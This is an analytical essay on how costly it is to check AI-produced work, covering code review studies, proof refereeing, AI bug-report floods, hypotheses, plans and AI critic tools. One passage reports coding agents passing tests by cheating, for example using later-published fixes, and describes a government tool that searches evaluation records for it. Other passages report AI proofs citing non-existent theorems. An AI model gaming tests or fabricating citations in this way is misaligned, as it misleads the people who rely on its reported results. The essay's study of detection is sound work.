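In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They decided whether they would merge each change without being told whether a human or an AI had written it. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written changes. Even adjusted for this strictness, their rejection rate for AI changes that passed the tests was roughly half. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve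 the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The gap between the test pass rate and the share of changes maintainers would merge can reverse a decision about whether to delegate. Delegating saves time when the ratio of checking time to writing time is smaller than the acceptance rate. If that ratio is 40% and 60% of changes pass the tests, delegating looks worthwhile. But if maintainers would merge only 30% of all changes, delegating loses time unless the rejected changes are quick to repair.

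Many of the rejected changes could probably have been fixed. The agents had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can revise a change after a reviewer comments on it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models. The maintainers' own standards also varied. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their rejections concerned details on which another maintainer might have disagreed.

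Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one specific change and aren't a neutral standard for every possible solution. For example, a correct fix might fail because its error message doesn't match the original programmer's exact words. This seems to have been rare in the maintainers' experiment. They reviewed the agent's changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found a change good enough to merge on only one.

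An agent may also pass the tests without doing the work. If the only test of an addition program is that 2 and 3 give 5, a program that always returns 5 passes. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, built a tool that searches records of its past evaluations for cheating. In one kind of cheating, the agent uses information it wouldn't have in the real setting. An agent asked to fix an old bug might look up the fix the project later published. CAISI's staff confirmed each reported case by hand, but NIST, its parent agency, warns that the tool may have missed others.

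An agent has the most reason to cheat on tasks that it can't solve. Suppose it can honestly solve 80 tasks out of 100. If it cheats to pass one of the other 20, one pass in 81 is false. If it cheats on all 20, every task passes its tests, but one pass in five is false. Keeping some tests where the agent can't see or edit them makes cheating harder, but those tests don't catch changes that work but that nobody will want to maintain.

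### What happened when firms adopted coding agents

Somebody therefore has to read the changes. The best evidence on how much work that takes comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They used data from Jellyfish, a company whose software helps firms track their engineers' work, including the code they write, pull requests, calendar meetings, tasks in the tracking program Jira, and the use of AI tools.

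Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Suppose firms with new coding agents go from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while firms without agents go from 100 to 110 over the same months. The adopters would probably have gained about 10 anyway, so the estimated effect of the agents is 30 extra pull requests a month. This assumes that both groups would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because when a firm adopts agents depends partly on how long it takes to complete security checks, legal approval and trials, which may have little to do with how fast it is growing.

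Their paper has several versions with different numbers. According to Jellyfish, a preliminary version covered 500 companies and 100,000 engineers. The version of 4 August 2026 covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers. The software writer Chris Woodruff describes the version of 14 November in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). That version covers fewer firms but more recent months, and most of its effects are larger.

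| Effect of adopting coding agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Finished tasks | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Review time | Longer | +56.1% from submission to approval |
| Review comments | More | +38.6% per change |

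A task counts as finished when its code is in use. In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in finished tasks. A shift to larger tasks could hide a real gain, so they trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change. Older AI assistants, which suggest code as a person types, had smaller effects on the amount of code. The only statistically significant one was a 9% rise in commits (saved changes).

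The November estimate for finished tasks is slightly above the limit from August. The newer data include five more months, when firms may have had better tools or more practice with them. But finished work rose much less than code did. Dividing the November estimates gives about 19% more pull requests per finished task.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found an even wider gap in data from more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised the number of commits by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* adds that the extra apps didn't bring a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. Slow review can't explain that last result, since those apps had already been released,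 so some of the extra code may not have been worth much.

### Why slow review can mean that review is working

After reading the November paper, Woodruff withdrew his claim that most teams respond to large amounts of AI code by approving it without reading it properly. At the firms in the study, review became slower and more thorough. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

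In his reading, firms received many more changes of lower average quality, and finished work grew slowly because reviewers sent back the many that weren't ready. In the August version, Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision, which supports part of this reading. A shortage of reviewers' time alone would have made changes wait longer, but it wouldn't readily explain why a larger share needed revision.

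The same figures could have other causes. One engineer the economists interviewed said AI-written code had caused outages at his company, which then required a senior engineer to approve all such code. A rule like that slows review even if the code gets no worse. Some of the extra comments may also be about trivial things.

The November version also estimates that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. If both estimates are right, firms spent about 86% more time on review for each hour of coding. But review labour rose only about 6% more than the number of pull requests did. Reviewers therefore didn't spend much longer on each change, and much of the delay was probably spent waiting for a reviewer to start or for the author to reply.

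Near the end of that version, Chen and Stratton simulate the next few years. If review stays at its current speed, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%, to about 2.8 times the level in the first case. The simulation projects well beyond the few years of data used to fit the model, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Woodruff worries about what managers will do with these numbers. A firm can shorten its approval times by making changes easier to understand, or by having one AI model approve another's work. Both look the same on a chart of approval times, and the firm may not find out which of these happened until months later.

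The design has other weaknesses. Firms chose when to adopt agents, and if a firm also began demanding more output at that time, its results would reflect both changes. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be more disciplined than most. Jira bug reports don't measure outages or include faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### When reviewers can't keep up

One company's experience was closer to Woodruff's original claim. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. They reached the goal in the tenth month. By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

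The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. Because volume also grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests got no human review. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. The share covered by AI review bots rose from about 19% to 84%.

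He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Someone who approves a change without commenting may also have read it and found nothing wrong. But counts of reversals and quick fixes miss many faults, including working code that will be hard to change later.

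The same study offers a rough measure of whether AI code takes longer to check. The researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was announced, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than the others to get from first human review to merging. The AI-written changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, so AI authorship might not be the cause.

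The company's target may explain its result, but evidence from one company can't show whether it does. Engineers judged by merged pull requests have good reason to approve a colleague's work quickly and hope for the same in return. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data presumably had a mixture of goals, and on average their reviewers did the opposite.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and collected 2,590 survey answers in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare their work with the time before AI, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of review and 22% found it easier. Sixty percent said oversized changes had become more common, and 13% said less common. Reviewers also reported on how often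 they fell short of the thorough review they wanted to do, with 47% saying it happened more often than before and 19% less often. One interviewee complained, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review".

Descriptions that lacked the necessary context had become rarer for 47% of respondents and more common for only 20%, presumably because an AI system will write a description for every change. But 49% said that authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. A polished description doesn't help a reviewer much if the author can't answer questions about it.

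About 71% of reviewers also said that they now concentrate more on design and purpose, while 14% disagreed. Interviewees said this was because AI tools remove many small faults and because there is no longer time to read every line. The change makes better use of experts' time where the tools have removed the small faults, but reviewers who lack time to read every line are leaving those faults to the tools. In the survey, 40% of respondents said that subtly incorrect code had become more common, and 26% said it had become less common.

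AI review tools didn't solve the problem of volume. Of the respondents, 78% said the tools improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said they made the work faster. Yet those who used them reported no less difficulty keeping up, and slightly more on one measure. Newman and colleagues suggest that people turn to the tools because they have too much to review. We can't tell from the survey how respondents would have managed without AI, because 82% already used it for review and volume was rising. More than half said that AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code.

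About 9% of the developers invited to take the survey answered, and those who were fed up with reviewing may have been keener to take part. The survey also didn't support some of the complaints from the interviews. For example, interviewees said they kept seeing the same mistakes, but more survey respondents said repeated mistakes had become less common than said they had become more common. The interviewees were senior people with unusually heavy loads, so the burden may fall mostly on people like them.

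Reviewers at Meta have seen a similar change in the material they receive. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that over a year, the average human-submitted change there grew by 106% in lines of code, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to read as a year earlier. Agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and in some large groups thousands of changes were waiting.

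Surveys by companies that sell review tools give a similar picture but are weaker evidence. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, describes a survey of 377 people in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if managers believe this. Two other findings are harder to explain as advertising: 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that the same agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. These are still people's impressions of their own workplaces, so they are best treated as a reason to look at records like those He and colleagues used.

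According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but verification, review and security do. She also mentioned the systems that automatically build and test each change, which have more code to process too.

### What makes a change cheaper to check

Teams can spend less effort checking code by having people review fewer changes. Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues for this in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026). She would automate whatever tests can check and have people discuss the design before anyone writes the code. People would then review only the exceptions, such as changes to a security boundary, changes that could affect much of the system, or changes the team isn't confident about.

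Meta already does something similar. Its RADAR system, described by Houck, selects changes of low to medium risk, checks them with a mixture of AI review and conventional tools, and can approve them without a human. It had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 into use. These were reversed about a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents about one fiftieth as often. RADAR picks changes that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway, so these rates aren't evidence that automatic review beats human review. They do suggest that Meta can identify many of its safe changes in advance, which leaves its reviewers more time for the rest.

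When people still have to read a change, its size matters a great deal, because the reviewer has to consider how its parts affect one another as well as what each part does. Four changed files form six pairs that might interact, while eight files form 28. Splitting an eight-file change into two four-file changes leaves 12 pairs within the halves and 16 between them. The reviewer can ignore those 16 if the halves are independent, but otherwise splitting the change only makes the connections harder to see. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees had a team with several interdependent pull requests open at once, and nobody could tell what merging one of them would do.

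Authors can also check their own output before they ask for a review. Survey respondents could pick the two most helpful measures they had used or seen used, excluding AI review tools. The most popular choice, at 27%, was expecting authors to review their own work first, followed by giving reviewers more context on what the author intended, at 26%. Blocking oversized changes got 11%, though only 18% had tried it or seen it tried. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether the practices reduced missed errors.

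Self-review may not save time overall. Suppose a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each change, and half the changes come back after revision and take another 30 minutes each, for an average of 45 minutes per change. If 15 minutes of self-review reduces the share that comes back from a half to a quarter, the reviewer saves 7.5 minutes and the author spends 15. This can still be worthwhile if only the reviewer can do the job and the author has an agent writing the next change. With AI-written code, self-review also means the author has read the change at least once. Several interviewees described colleagues who hadn't read their changes and passed each review comment straight to the agent.

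Reviewers who know the code need less time to judge a change because they don't have to learn how the code works first. Woodruff reports that in the November version of the Harvard study, people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. He concludes that a firm can't simply hire more reviewers when changes pile up. New reviewers would have to learn the system first.

People also learn the code by reviewing it, so Houck worries that teams that automate review will understand their own systems less and less. Laycock shares the concern but thinks that working in pairs and designing together teach people more than reading finished changes. Teams might need to rely on those methods, since few developers want to do more reviewing. In research that Houck cites, developers wanted to spend about 7% of their time on it, or just under three hours of a 40-hour week, while the median respondent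 in Newman and colleagues' survey spent six to ten hours a week. One of their interviewees has built an agent that could review changes every day, but he is reluctant to let it run without him because he mainly learns what is happening in the product by reviewing.

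## Checking papers, reports, hypotheses and plans

Tests can't show whether a code change is worth having, but they catch a lot of bad code before anyone reads it. No program does the same for a research paper, a market report or a plan to move a warehouse. A person has to read them, and checking some of them takes much more work than reading them.

### Proofs written for people to read

Most mathematical proofs are still written in prose. A referee has to check that each step follows, that the cited theorems exist and apply, and that the argument proves the stated result. The best evidence on how much work this takes for AI-written proofs comes from First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions are not yet published, so AI systems can't look up the answers.

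In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted a first batch of ten questions in *First Proof* and kept their own answers encrypted for a short time while companies and amateurs tried to solve them. Nobody graded the attempts formally, and some were very hard to judge. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Google DeepMind's system seemed to have solved six of the ten, but experts disagreed about one of its proofs. The AI systems sometimes made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation or cited a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is.

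For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems themselves on ten problems whose human proofs took at most eight pages. They recruited 30 expert referees, who met for two days to grade 39 solutions. Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it, and the editors used their reports to give it one of four grades. A solution with a mathematical gap needed "minor revisions" if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without another review, and "major revisions" if the fix would need checking.

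The editors rated 5 solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to 3, and rejected 19. If the first two grades count as usable, the acceptance rate was 44%.

Thirty people working two eight-hour days spend 480 hours, or about 12 hours per solution. Each solution had two or three readers, so one reading took very roughly five hours, including discussion and writing the report. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the cheapest of the four systems, produced its solutions for about $12 each.

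Whether five hours is a lot depends on the problem. The mathematicians who contributed the problems said how long they took to solve them, which allows a rough estimate of the ratio between checking time and solving time.

| Field of the problem | Authors' time to solve it | Checking ratio for a five-hour reading | Usable AI solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | 3 to 4 hours | 1.3 to 1.7 | 4 of 4 |
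| Metric geometry | About 27 hours (a third of two weeks' work) | 0.19 | 0 of 4 |
| Random differential equations | 4 to 5 weeks | About 0.03 | 1 of 4 |

Only the third problem was worth delegating, even though three of its four solutions were wrong, because it was the only one with a checking ratio below its acceptance rate. All four systems solved the topology problem, but the people who wrote it could have solved it in less time than a five-hour reading. These ratios are crude because the referees probably read the short topology solutions faster than average, and they hadn't solved the problems themselves.

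The referees noticed that AI systems tended to prove routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest one. One solution to the geometry problem cited a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the one cited was essentially the statement the system had to prove. A solution to the random-equation problem cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. The organisers thought a non-expert would find this error hard to pinpoint.

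A competent referee therefore finds the hardest step and starts there. If that step fails, she doesn't need to check the rest. But she has to know the field well enough to recognise the hardest step, and even then a bad proof can take longer to judge than a good one. One rejected solution relied on a supposed fact about geometric objects called matroids, but that fact isn't in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it.

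Correct solutions could be slow to check too. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that some were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. A solution that needs major revisions may still save time. For one such solution, to a problem on operator algebras, a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite the proof. The people who posed the problem thought that a strong graduate student would need two or three weeks to produce a proof from scratch.

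In October, First Proof (2026) tested five newer systems on ten problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, academic software that calls several models many times and has them check the work, solved nine for $1,888. Thirty reviewers again met for two days to check the proofs, so the cost of producing proofs had fallen much faster than the cost of checking them.

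ProofCouncil can still be worth its extra cost because it leaves people with fewer bad proofs to read. Suppose checking one solution takes an expert ten hours. Experts spend 14.3 hours per usable solution if seven in ten are usable, and 11.1 hours if nine in ten are. ProofCouncil costs about $205 more per usable solution and saves about 3.2 hours of checking, so it pays for itself if an expert's hour costs more than about $65.

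A system can also save referees' time by declining a problem when it has no answer. To encourage this, the October test gave negative marks for wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), Anthropic's system Siege declined five problems and solved three of the other five. If it had submitted wrong answers to the five it declined, the referees would have had to read ten solutions instead of five for the same three correct ones.

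### More papers than referees

First Proof chose short problems and recruited its referees in advance. When OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers on 6 October, nobody had arranged for them to be checked. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that a typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, and very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems and released papers on 372 of them.

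Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, says that 300 results had a machine-checked proof, which leaves about 420 manuscripts for people to read. At 12 hours each, as in First Proof's June test, reading them would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. The true figure is probably much higher, because some of the papers, including one of 199 pages, are far longer than First Proof's solutions.

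Some of the papers also depend on others in the release. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two had used its construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A 62-page paper on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the release, so a referee would have to check those results too before confirming its theorem. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be 86%.

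Ordinary peer review was under strain before this. NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference whose review process Leike used as an example, received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020. At his estimate of 12 hours of reviewing per paper, those submissions needed about 259,000 hours, or 130 years of full-time work.

Authors do most of this reviewing, which works because writing a paper has taken much longer than reviewing one. A group that spends 1,000 hours on a paper and 12 hours reviewing in return adds about 1% to its workload. If AI reduces the writing to 100 hours per paper and the group writes ten papers in the same 1,000 hours, its fair share of reviewing rises to 120 hours. That adds 12% to its workload, even though reviewing has become no harder.

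Institutions have responded by restricting what they will consider. In October 2025 arXiv, the website where researchers post papers before publication, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them. AI had made such papers easy to write, and arXiv's volunteer moderators couldn't keep up. For its 2026 meeting, ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models and warned that it might reject papers that broke the rule. The arXiv rule saves its moderators time but sends the papers to journals and conferences, which are also short of reviewers. A reviewer who learns from a disclosure how a paper was written still has to check whether it is right.

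Mathematicians have asked authors to do more of the checking themselves. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and more than 2,600 people have signed, warns that AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to distinguish from correct proofs. It asks authors to disclose their tools, give precise and complete references, and supply formal proofs where feasible. Under the declaration, the human authors remain solely responsible for correctness. It also suggests that professional bodies might require a human description of the central argument, or an outside review before submission.

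These requests would help with the faults that First Proof's referees found. If a reference includes a theorem number, a reader can discover within minutes that the theorem doesn't exist. If a person has to describe the central argument, at least one person has to find the hard step before the referee does. But the declaration can't be enforced, and a company that publishes its results on its own website doesn't need a journal's approval.

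### Reports and their sources

A reviewer can check most factual reports one claim at a time, because they contain no chain of deductions. For each citation, she can ask whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is reliable. Each question takes longer to answer than the one before. If a report has 60 citations and looking up a title takes a minute, she can confirm in an hour that the sources exist. If finding and reading the relevant passage takes eight minutes per citation, checking that the sources support the claims takes a full working day.

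In 2023, Sewon Min and colleagues measured the cost of a simple version of this check by paying people to compare AI-written biographies with Wikipedia, one fact at a time. It cost about $4 per biography. AI systems make fewer factual errors now, but people don't look things up any faster. The task was also unusually easy, because the texts were short and the checkers knew in advance which source to use. A market report, by contrast, may cite forty documents, some of them long or behind paywalls.

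Reviewers often skip even the quickest check. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 made-up citations in more than 50 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers it had scanned. Several reviewers had read each of those papers. Confirming that a reference exists takes about a minute, but a reviewer with 12 hours of harder questions to answer may reasonably assume that the author has checked.

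First Proof's results suggest that made-up sources are becoming a smaller part of the problem. In June, the referees flagged missing or incorrect citations in at least 23 of the 39 solutions. Several solutions to one problem followed a published paper closely, sometimes line by line, without properly crediting its author. By October the best systems cited the literature much better, but the reviewers still judged only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions to have adequate citations. ProofCouncil, which uses the same model, had seven. A missing citation takes longer to detect than a false one because the reader has nothing on the page to look up. The referees noticed the missing citations because they already knew the papers.

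The same difficulty affects reports with no false statements. A report might accurately cite three studies that found a drug effective and leave out a fourth that found no effect. A reviewer who checked every citation would find no errors, but the conclusion could still be wrong. To catch the omission, she would have to search the literature herself, which is a large part of the author's job.

Spot checks can save time if the reviewer only wants to know whether a report is careless. Suppose she checks 20 of the 60 citations, chosen at random. If 12 of the 60 are wrong, the chance that she sees none of them is about 0.4%. If only three are wrong, the chance is 29%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the report isn't full of errors, but if an error in a single figure could ruin a decision, she should check that figure directly.

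### How cURL stopped paying for bug reports

A report of a software flaw contains one claim that somebody can test. cURL is a widely used open-source program for transferring data, and its small team of maintainers checks every report of a security flaw. In 2019 the project began paying people who found real flaws. cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the payments would stop on 31 January 2026.

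People had been using AI to submit many false reports. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions* says seven arrived within one 16-hour period in January. By Stenberg's count, fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. He wrote in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people, usually for half an hour but sometimes for up to three hours.

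False reports take so much time to check because they include no input that a maintainer could run to test the claim. To reject a claim that a function could write past the end of a block of memory, for example, she has to trace every route by which data could reach that function and confirm that an earlier check always prevents this. If she dismisses the report too quickly, she may leave a real vulnerability in widely used software.

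Suppose that confirming a true report takes 10 minutes and rejecting a false one takes an hour. If one report in twenty is true, maintainers spend 10 minutes on the true one and 19 hours on the others. If 94.2% are true, the share that outside firms found among the candidates from Anthropic's models, maintainers spend an average of less than 14 minutes per real flaw. The time spent per real flaw differs by a factor of more than 80, even though confirming or rejecting a report takes the same time in both cases.

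Stenberg tried other measures before he ended the payments. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

Even honest answers on the form wouldn't have separated good reports from bad ones. According to a news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes. Requiring a working demonstration in every report would have been a better filter, though it would have excluded some real flaws that are hard to demonstrate.

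By April 2026, Stenberg wrote that good AI reports had largely replaced poor ones, and that there were so many that he spent hours a day on them. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI models had also become much better at finding flaws. The maintainers now spend less time refuting bad reports, but they still have to fix the flaws that good reports describe, and fixing a flaw takes much longer than confirming it.

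### Hypotheses that have to wait for an experiment

A maintainer can run a bug demonstration as soon as it arrives. Someone evaluating a scientific hypothesis can do some of the work immediately, such as checking whether it fits existing data and predicts something that rival explanations don't. But after that she usually needs an experiment and has to wait for the result.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. The search took nearly 20,000 hours of machine work in total. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

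The announcement contains several claims that need different checks. A biologist can quickly confirm that the DNA sequences exist, because the agents found them in databases. It is harder to establish whether the finding is new, because a reviewer can search published papers but not other people's unpublished work. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team couldn't read them.

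To learn what the enzymes do, biologists have to make them in the laboratory and test them under various conditions. Cells take time to grow, and a negative result may mean only that the biologists tried the wrong conditions. More laboratories could test more hypotheses at once, but each experiment would still take about as long. If an experiment takes three months and a laboratory can run four at a time, the laboratory can test 16 hypotheses a year, however many the agents propose.

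A positive result doesn't settle the question either. Suppose an experiment detects 80% of true hypotheses but also gives a positive result for 5% of false ones. If one hypothesis in ten is true, 64% of positive results are correct. If AI adds so many weaker ideas that only one in a hundred is true, only 14% of positive results from the same experiment are correct.

The usual remedy is to repeat the experiments that gave a positive result. In the second case, only about 6% of the hypotheses do, so this adds only about 6% to the number of experiments. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, a hypothesis that passes both has a 72% chance of being true. But repetition doubles the wait, and it doesn't help if the same flaw in the method affects both rounds.

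Choosing which hypotheses to test also takes judgement. Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's editors, told Moskowitz about a colleague who had used AI to generate 100 research questions over a few months, one of which was really good. If judging each question took 15 minutes, the colleague spent 25 hours finding it. That may be worth it if the question leads to years of productive work, but it would take years to know whether it does.

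### Plans, and the things they leave out

Plans combine many of these difficulties. Suppose a company asks an AI system to plan moving its warehouse to a new building. The plan assumes 40 things, including that the lease starts on 1 March, the internet connection takes six weeks to install, and most of the staff will accept the longer commute. The operations manager could write the plan herself in 12 hours. If she needs 15 minutes to check each assumption, checking them all takes 10 hours.

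The checking ratio is 10/12, or 0.83. If 70% of such plans are good enough to use, delegation takes more time than it saves, because 0.83 is larger than 0.7. On average she would spend 10 hours checking and 3.6 hours rewriting plans that fail, for a total of 13.6 hours, compared with 12 hours to write the plan herself. To break even, she would have to check each assumption in 12.6 minutes. Delegation would save time if she could repair a failed plan in four hours instead of starting again, since the average would fall to 11.2 hours.

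This calculation covers only the checking of what the plan contains. The plan may not mention that the fire service has to inspect the new shelving before anyone can store goods on it. In that case, all 40 assumptions could be true and the move would still fail. She can't find the missing inspection by checking the plan's contents, so she has to ask what a move like this requires and then see whether the plan covers it. Wentworth's point that much of expertise lies in knowing what to ask applies here. By the time she has listed everything the move requires, she has done much of the work of writing her own plan.

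Assumptions that are each correct can also conflict. The electricians may be free in the second week of March and the shelving may arrive that week too, but both jobs need the building's only loading bay. Forty assumptions form 780 pairs. At one minute per pair, checking them all would take her 13 hours, longer than writing the plan would take. In practice she would put all the tasks on a calendar and look for clashes, but then she is building her own schedule to compare with the AI's. If the two differ, she also has to work out which is wrong.

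She can avoid some of this work by checking only the assumptions that could sink the plan. Suppose there are 12 of these among the 40, and checking them takes three hours and catches 80% of bad plans. Including the time to rewrite the plans she rejects, she spends an average of 5.9 hours per plan, and she accepts a bad plan six times in a hundred. This saves time over writing the plan herself as long as a bad plan loses the company less than about 102 hours of work. The partial check would therefore save time on a plan for an office party, but not on one whose failure would keep a warehouse from opening for a week.

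Random spot checks suit plans with many similar parts, such as 200 price quotes from suppliers, but they are a poor way to find a single omission, such as a missing inspection.

Comparing alternatives can reveal omissions. If someone asks for three separate plans and only one mentions the fire inspection, they know to look into it. Suppose each plan has a 30% chance of leaving it out. If the omissions were independent, all three plans would leave it out less than 3% of the time. But plans from the same AI model are likely to share omissions, so the real figure could be close to 30%. The best of the three plans may also be bad, which comparing them would not show.

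A small trial can expose faults that nobody thought to look for. The company could move one aisle of goods first and try to fill orders from the new building for a week. If the shelving needs an inspection or the scanners don't work there, the staff will find out while most of the stock is still in the old warehouse. This works when faults show up quickly and the company can undo the damage. It is less useful for faults that depend on scale, such as too many lorries blocking the loading bay.

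## Using AI to make checking cheaper

A manager who checks every assumption in a moving plan can still overlook a missing fire inspection. If an AI critic flags that the new shelving needs one, she can confirm it with a phone call. AI could reduce the work of checking mainly in this way, by searching the whole work for possible flaws so that the human only has to judge the ones it reports.

An AI critic helps only if it finds flaws that the human reviewer would have missed, without raising so many false alarms that the reviewer overlooks the real flaws. This is difficult to measure because nobody knows all the flaws in work that is hard to check. In his 2023 talk, Leike recommended a randomised trial. Researchers take a real piece of work, plant a flaw in a copy, and show reviewers either the original or the copy, with or without AI help. Because the researchers know where the flaw is, they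 can count how often each group finds it.

### What AI critics find

In a similar, earlier OpenAI study, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Reviewers working alone found the flaw 27% of the time, and reviewers who also saw eight AI-written criticisms found it 45% of the time. The help didn't make the reviewers' own criticisms much less reliable, since the summary's writer considered 71% of them valid with help and 73% without.

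Reviewers who used the AI critics took slightly longer because they wrote down more criticisms. But a higher detection rate can save a lot of time overall, even if checking is no faster. Suppose 30% of the AI's output on a two-hour task is faulty and each missed error wastes 1,200 minutes. Raising the detection rate from 27% to 45% would then save an average of 58 minutes per task.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than a separate group of contractors did, even though those reviewers had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's review to the human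 one 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from its review and deleted or edited the comments, the edited reviews caught about as many bugs and made fewer false claims. The code samples were short, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work on a large program.

False alarms matter because someone has to check each one. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for when a comment is worth showing to a programmer. If q is the chance that the comment is right, S the time saved by catching the flaw, c the time needed to check the comment and f the extra damage from a false alarm, the expected benefit is

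qS − c − (1 − q)f

Suppose a flaw wastes an hour if nobody catches it, and a false alarm wastes five minutes on top of the time spent checking it. A comment that takes ten minutes to check is then worth showing if it has at least a 23% chance of being right. If it takes half an hour to check, the threshold rises to 54%. Comments that include an input on which the program fails are quicker to check, so they are worth showing at a lower chance of being right than comments that offer only an opinion.

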